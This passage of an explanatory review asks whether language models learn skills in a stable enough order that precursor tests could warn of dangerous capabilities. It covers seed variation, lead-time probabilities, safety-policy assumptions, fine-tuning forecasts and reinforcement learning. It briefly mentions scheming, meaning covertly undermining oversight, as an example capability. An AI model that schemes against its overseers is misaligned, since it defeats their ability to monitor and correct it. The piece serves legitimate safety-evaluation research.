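Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so a model near 0% was not giving valid answers. The two clusters mainly separate models that had learned the multiple-choice format from those that had not. Only models clearly above 25% had also recovered some of the knowledge the questions test.

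The clusters in the 10% mixture remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that there was only one cluster (p < 0.001). However, loss on the training data as a whole had a single smooth peak across the 80 runs. Models with similar overall loss can therefore differ in whether they have a particular skill.

With 10% MMLU data, all runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or more. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its size. But they also trained it for five passes through the data, compared with two for the smaller model, so the extra training may explain some of the difference.

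The 80 runs also replaced only two parts of a finished model and shared the rest of its pretrained weights. The experiment therefore shows how much chance affects relearning an answer format, but not whether 80 complete pretraining runs would divide in the same way. Those runs might vary more, because everything in the model would differ, or less, because each would have far longer to learn the format.

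In another experiment, the researchers did train models from scratch, to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model should move the main clause's auxiliary verb and produce "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that always moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules gave the right answer for every question in the training data, so the researchers could only tell from the test which rule a model had learned.

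When 90% of the copied statements in the training data had a structure that encourages the correct rule, six-layer models divided into clusters, with most scoring 100% on the test and some scoring 0%. Three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. The models that scored 0% had learned the other rule, and more training might never have changed that.

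### How a shared order and random timing can both be true

The worked example suggests that the order is more stable for some pairs of skills than for others, so the evidence for a shared order and the evidence for chance are compatible. Skills differ enormously in how common and how hard they are, and no ordinary change of seed will make a model learn algebra before it learns to predict "the". But many skills are learned at about the same time, and a small advantage can decide which of them comes first.

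Suppose the seed can at most halve or double the time at which each skill emerges. Two skills whose typical times differ by more than a factor of four will then always emerge in the same order, but two with nearly the same typical time may switch order in almost half of all pairs of runs. The rank correlation between runs can therefore be high even when skills with similar times often switch order, as in the earlier example with 80 skills.

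The theory also predicts that neighboring quanta will change places far more easily late in the order than early, if chance changes learning times by a similar percentage throughout training. Later neighbors are closer in frequency. With the exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured for Pythia, the most common quantum is about 2.1 times as common as the second, while the hundredth is only 1.1% more common than the next. Wang and colleagues did find looser agreement for expressions learned late, though in modular arithmetic rather than language.

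Frequency isn't the only factor. Abilities that depend on finding a rare attention pattern seem to vary much more between seeds than others do. Such a skill may be quite common in the training text and still appear at an unpredictable time, so it needs a much wider gap to secure its place in the order. If it never appears in some runs, no gap can guarantee that it comes before a later skill.

This account fits the evidence, but no published study seems to have tested it directly. A researcher could measure when many skills emerge in each of the ten PolyPythias seeds and check whether the skills that swap order between seeds are mostly those with similar average emergence times. The checkpoints for this are already public.

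## Is the order stable enough to give early warning of a dangerous capability?

Two skills are most likely to swap order between runs when models learn them at about the same time. This makes early warning harder, because a precursor task is useful only if models pass it shortly before the dangerous capability appears. Models also learn to copy a word before they gain any dangerous capability, but every model learns this, so passing a copying test doesn't show how close a model is to the capability.

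A precursor has to appear before the dangerous capability in nearly every training run, and early enough for the developer to test for it, check the result and act, for instance by pausing training or tightening security. It also shouldn't appear in many models that never acquire the dangerous capability, or developers will stop taking the warning seriously.

A rank correlation over many skills hardly changes when two neighboring skills swap places, so it can't show that the order of one particular pair is stable enough to give early warning. Measuring how often that pair swaps requires recording when each skill appears in many training runs.

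Showing that a precursor reliably appears before a dangerous capability takes many runs. PolyPythias has ten runs per model size. If the precursor came first in all ten, the true failure rate, meaning how often it doesn't come first, could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299.

### The chance that the warning comes first

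Suppose that precursor A and dangerous capability B each emerge at a somewhat different time in every run, and that these times follow normal distributions (bell curves) with means μ_A and μ_B and standard deviations σ_A and σ_B. The lead time is B's emergence time minus A's. If the two times are jointly normal, the lead time is normal too, with mean μ_B − μ_A and standard deviation

σ_lead = √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2r σ_A σ_B)

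Here r is the correlation, across runs, between the times at which A and B emerge. It is positive if runs that learn A late also tend to learn B late. It differs from the rank correlation in earlier sections, which compares the order of many skills in two runs.

With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the probability that A comes first is

P(A before B) = Φ((μ_B − μ_A) / σ_lead)

and the probability of a lead of at least L is

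P(lead ≥ L) = Φ((μ_B − μ_A − L) / σ_lead)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that skill A emerges at 100 billion tokens on average and skill B at 140 billion, with standard deviations of 20 and 30 billion. If the times are independent, the standard deviation of the lead, σ_lead, is √1,300, or about 36 billion. A comes first with probability Φ(40/36), or 87%, and leads by at least 20 billion tokens in 71% of runs. If the correlation between the times, r, is 0.6, σ_lead falls to about 24 billion, and the probabilities rise to 95% and 80%. The correlation helps because a slow run delays both skills, so the gap between them varies less.

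Even in the better case, one run in five gives less than 20 billion tokens of warning, or about half a percent of OLMo 2 7B's pretraining. For 99% of runs to give at least that much warning, the average gap would have to be 76 billion tokens instead of 40 billion.

These figures are for a developer who notices A the moment it emerges. In practice, the developer finds out at the next test, which comes 10 billion tokens later on average if there is a test every 20 billion tokens.

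| | Independent times | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A emerges before B | 87% | 95% |
| Lead of at least 20 billion tokens | 71% | 80% |
| The same, with a test every 5 billion tokens | 69% | 77% |
| The same, with a test every 20 billion tokens | 61% | 66% |

Using several precursors reduces the chance of missing a warning, but the benefit is limited because they tend to fail together when B is unusually early. Suppose that there are three, each like A, and that the developer acts as soon as any of them appears. With independent times, each fails to give 20 billion tokens of warning in 29% of runs. All three fail in about 14% of runs, compared with 2% if their failures were unrelated. More precursors also mean more false alarms. If each has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 27%.

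The normal distribution also overstates how reliable the order is, because it assumes that every run learns both skills, and some runs never learn a skill that others do. If one in ten of the runs that learn B never learned A, the 95% in the table would drop to 86%, and even a much larger gap could not raise it above 90%.

### A forecast that worked in small models

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint, comes closest to testing a precursor by these standards. It studies a harmless capability, copying repeated text with induction heads. The precursor is an attention head that attends to the previous token, and induction heads rely on it.

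The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers with the same settings and different seeds, trained on an artificial language in which passages repeat. Copying emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the precursor appeared 825 to 1,125 steps earlier in all 30 runs. This lead varied by only 300 steps, while emergence times varied by 1,750, so the runs that formed the precursor early were nearly always the ones that learned to copy early (rank correlation 0.977). A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs just as well, but it gave a median of only 50 steps' notice, when the change was already under way.

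To measure false alarms, the study also trained models that could not learn to copy. Ten were trained on the same language without repetition, and five had only one layer, which is too few to form induction heads. None triggered the alarm. But when the study changed the language so that knowing the previous token was useful in itself, the precursor appeared in all ten models that couldn't learn to copy.

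A component can therefore be necessary for a capability and still be a poor warning sign, if models can also learn it for other reasons. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required early signs of copying in the model's output at the same checkpoint. The median lead in this language was 1,900 steps.

The lead time changed with the training settings, and halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long. But the ratio stayed roughly constant, with copying emerging at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off. The study fixed a range around this ratio in advance and tested it on five new runs with a learning rate it had not used before. All five fell inside the range. If the same ratio held for a precursor that emerged at 100 billion tokens, the developer would have 19 billion tokens of training in which to react.

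The precursor also appeared before copying in public checkpoints from Pythia and two generations of OLMo. In OLMo 2, the precursor was present at 1 billion tokens, when copying had not yet appeared. This is encouraging, but each public model is a single run, so these results can't show how often the order fails.

This method is far from ready for use on large models. According to the study, most capabilities of concern have no known precursor inside the network. Developers also train each of the largest models only once, and they have no comparison models in which the capability was blocked, which they would need to measure a false-alarm rate. Even in this study, where none of the 33 blocked models set off the combined rule, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 9%.

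### Monitoring a run by its order of skills

At best, the order has a modest practical use. Liu and colleagues suggest giving their tasks to a model during pretraining to see whether it is acquiring capabilities ahead of or behind schedule. Since models from different families agree on much of the order, this should work for skills that are far apart in it. A model that can't yet form plurals is unlikely to solve multistep problems, but one that has just started to translate may soon solve them. The tests are short and a program can score them, so a developer could use them to decide when to begin slower, more expensive tests for dangerous capabilities.

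A schedule from one training recipe may be wrong for another, though. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained 254-million-parameter models on about 100 billion tokens of web text. One had first been trained to continue formal logical proofs for about 2.5 billion tokens. On 17 of the tasks from Liu and colleagues, this model reached an average accuracy of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than the model that started from random weights. At the end of training it scored 87.4%, against 77.3% for the model that started from random weights.

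The two models' final perplexities were 11.07 and 11.18, a difference of 1%, so a developer watching only perplexity would have had little reason to think that the schedule had moved by more than a third of the run. The gain was also uneven, and clearest in word forms, reading comprehension and composite tasks. If a change of recipe speeds up the dangerous capability more than its precursor, the precursor gives less warning.

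The 36 billion figure might differ with other seeds, since Cheng and colleagues trained one full run per condition. They also kept only tasks that at least one of their pre-trained models learned to 80%, so the comparison doesn't cover harder tasks.

Using the order to warn of a specific dangerous capability would go well beyond the evidence. Researchers have timed whole skills across repeated language-model runs only in models of up to 410 million parameters. Those skills are elementary, with three-step arithmetic among the harder ones. None of the studies of learning order measured a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a computer system, so nobody knows where in the order one would appear or which elementary skills would come just before it. The training maps in PolyPythias don't give early warning either, because their predictions were unreliable before step 120,000 of 143,000.

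### What safety policies assume

AI developers nevertheless built the idea of a warning into their first safety policies. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) lists three: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from 2024. Each policy sets capability thresholds and specifies when the company should add safety measures before a model crosses them. To add those measures in time, the company has to know that the model is getting close to a threshold.

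Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe how precursor tests are supposed to give early warning in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. If a model fails the tests, the developer assumes it is safe to continue scaling up for a while, then tests again. This requires a large enough gap in difficulty between the precursor tasks and the dangerous capability, sometimes called a safety buffer. According to the paper, the original Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies discussed this buffer explicitly, while OpenAI's framework and a later version of Anthropic's policy relied on one without saying so. Developers revise these policies, so this describes them as of 2024.

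Barnett and Thiergart think the assumption that an earlier capability will give warning of a dangerous one is poorly supported. The dangerous capability may follow so soon that it appears before the next test. Or the two may appear together, for example because a third factor causes both. Barnett and Thiergart argue from possible cases and do not measure learning order. The evidence from training runs supports them on skills that emerge close together, but not on skills that emerge far apart.

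When a skill appears to emerge also depends on how it is tested. On one test of exploiting software flaws known as buffer overflows, GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded in 5% of cases. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure for using them, without changing its weights, it succeeded in 71% on the first attempt. A developer who tests the precursor carefully and the dangerous capability carelessly can therefore believe that there is a gap between their emergence times when there isn't one.

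Another proposal is meant to guarantee the order by definition. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) calls a capability precursory if a more advanced one is impossible without it. Its example is scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. A system can't reason that it needs to undermine other people's oversight unless it can already reason that other people can affect it. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that standards bodies agree on a list of precursory capabilities, which companies would treat as the last red lines before the dangerous ones.

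If one capability requires another, no random seed can reverse their order. But the two can still emerge together, so testing for the prerequisite may give no early warning. It is also hard to know which prerequisite to test for. Some composite tasks emerged before their supposed components, so people can be wrong about which steps a model needs. This happened even with a task as simple as giving the first letter of a word, and reasoning about oversight is much harder to split into parts.

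### Prediction by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning weak models directly on the task of interest can give a warning without any precursor task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so earlier in training, than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on more examples made this happen earlier still.

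They described a model's accuracy on a task as flat until the loss falls to a certain point, E, and rising in a straight line after that:

accuracy = base + slope × max(E − loss, 0)

The point E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, n:

E(n) = k × (log n)^α + c

The method then works as follows:

1. Take several checkpoints of a model that still performs at about chance.
2. Fine-tune each of them on different amounts of task data and measure the accuracy.
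3. Fit both equations to all the results at once.
4. Set n to the handful of examples that would go in an ordinary prompt. E(n) is then the predicted loss at which the skill appears without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted the equations to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early the method still worked.

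| Benchmark | Compute at emergence, relative to the most trained checkpoint needed for the prediction |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Compute is proportional to tokens within a single run, so we can roughly compare these fine-tuning results with the warning that precursors give. In the invented example, B emerges after 1.4 times as many tokens as A, and copying emerged after 1.19 times as many steps as its precursor. Fine-tuning gave much more warning than either. It also predicts when a model starts to improve at a task, which is earlier and therefore safer than predicting when it becomes good at it.

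The method is less reliable than it looks in the table. On GSM8K, one prediction failed between two that succeeded. The method also assumes that models with the same loss have the same skills, and the researchers warn that this may not hold for models with a different architecture or training method. They tried to forecast a harder skill, solving the programming problems in the APPS benchmark. They used LLaMA 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters, which almost always failed at these problems, and predicted that the skill would appear at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model of that size, so nobody can check the prediction.

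A further problem with dangerous capabilities is that someone has to collect examples of the dangerous task and train models on them. Some of those models will then have the capability, because the prediction depends on seeing where fine-tuned models start to succeed. The developer should treat this as a finding in its own right, because if a few hundred examples are enough to bring out the capability, anyone who obtains the weights could do the same, whatever the forecast for the model without fine-tuning. The researchers also expect fine-tuning on one task to be less effective for capabilities that combine many skills, such as acting as an autonomous agent, so the method may work less well for them.

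### Reinforcement learning can change the order

Nearly all the evidence on learning order comes from pretraining. Developers usually then train the model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm raises the probability of the kinds of attempts that succeed. A skill tends to come early in pretraining if it helps predict many tokens, whereas in reinforcement learning the model can only learn from a task if some of its attempts succeed.

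Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tracked the order directly in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one answer is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. The researchers sorted the answers by structure and trained on about the same number of puzzles of each kind, so frequency can't explain which kind the models learned first.

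The models first mastered balanced expressions, in which the last operation joins two parts of equal size. The hardest had a simple left side and a complicated right side. For puzzles with four numbers and a division as the last operation, this is how often the finished models were right when they gave an answer of each type:

| Structure | Example | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
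|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (a + b) ÷ (c − d) | 88% | 91% |
| Complicated left side | (a × b − c) ÷ d | 77% | 83% |
| Complicated right side | a ÷ (b − c ÷ d) | 61% | 80% |

Park and colleagues suggest that the last type is hard because a model writes from left to right, so it has to write the division before it has computed what to divide by.

When trained on worked solutions instead of with reinforcement learning, the models learned the structures in a different order. Because the task stayed the same, this is the most direct evidence that the training method can change the order of skills. But the puzzles are artificial, and the researchers discarded unstable runs, which left two of three seeds for each of the smaller models, too few to show how stable either order is.

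The choice of training tasks can also remove the delay between a precursor and the capability it should warn of. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared training on single skills with training on tasks that chain different skills together. Training on single skills did little or nothing for the chained tasks. Training on chained tasks improved both, and the models did about as well on single skills as models trained only on those. If the single skills were precursors to a dangerous combination, a developer who trained on them alone could see them improve for a long time without the combination appearing, while a developer who trained on chained tasks could see both improve together and get no warning.

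Training on easier tasks can also determine whether a model learns a hard one at all. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a model had to find a path through a branching network. When the training mixture included small networks as well as large ones, the model learned to solve all of them, including large ones that the original model could not solve. The paper's explanation is that the easy cases teach reusable steps, such as following a branch to its end and then going back. Here the easier skill helps the model learn the harder one, as a precursor should. But the developer's choice of mixture affects when the harder skill is learned, so a lead time measured on one mixture may not apply to another.

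None of these three studies timed the same skills in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so they can't show how often reinforcement learning reverses the order seen in pretraining. Testing for precursors only during pretraining would miss any such reversal. A lead time measured in pretraining tokens also can't be applied to reinforcement learning, where progress is measured in attempts and rewards, because nobody has published a conversion rate.
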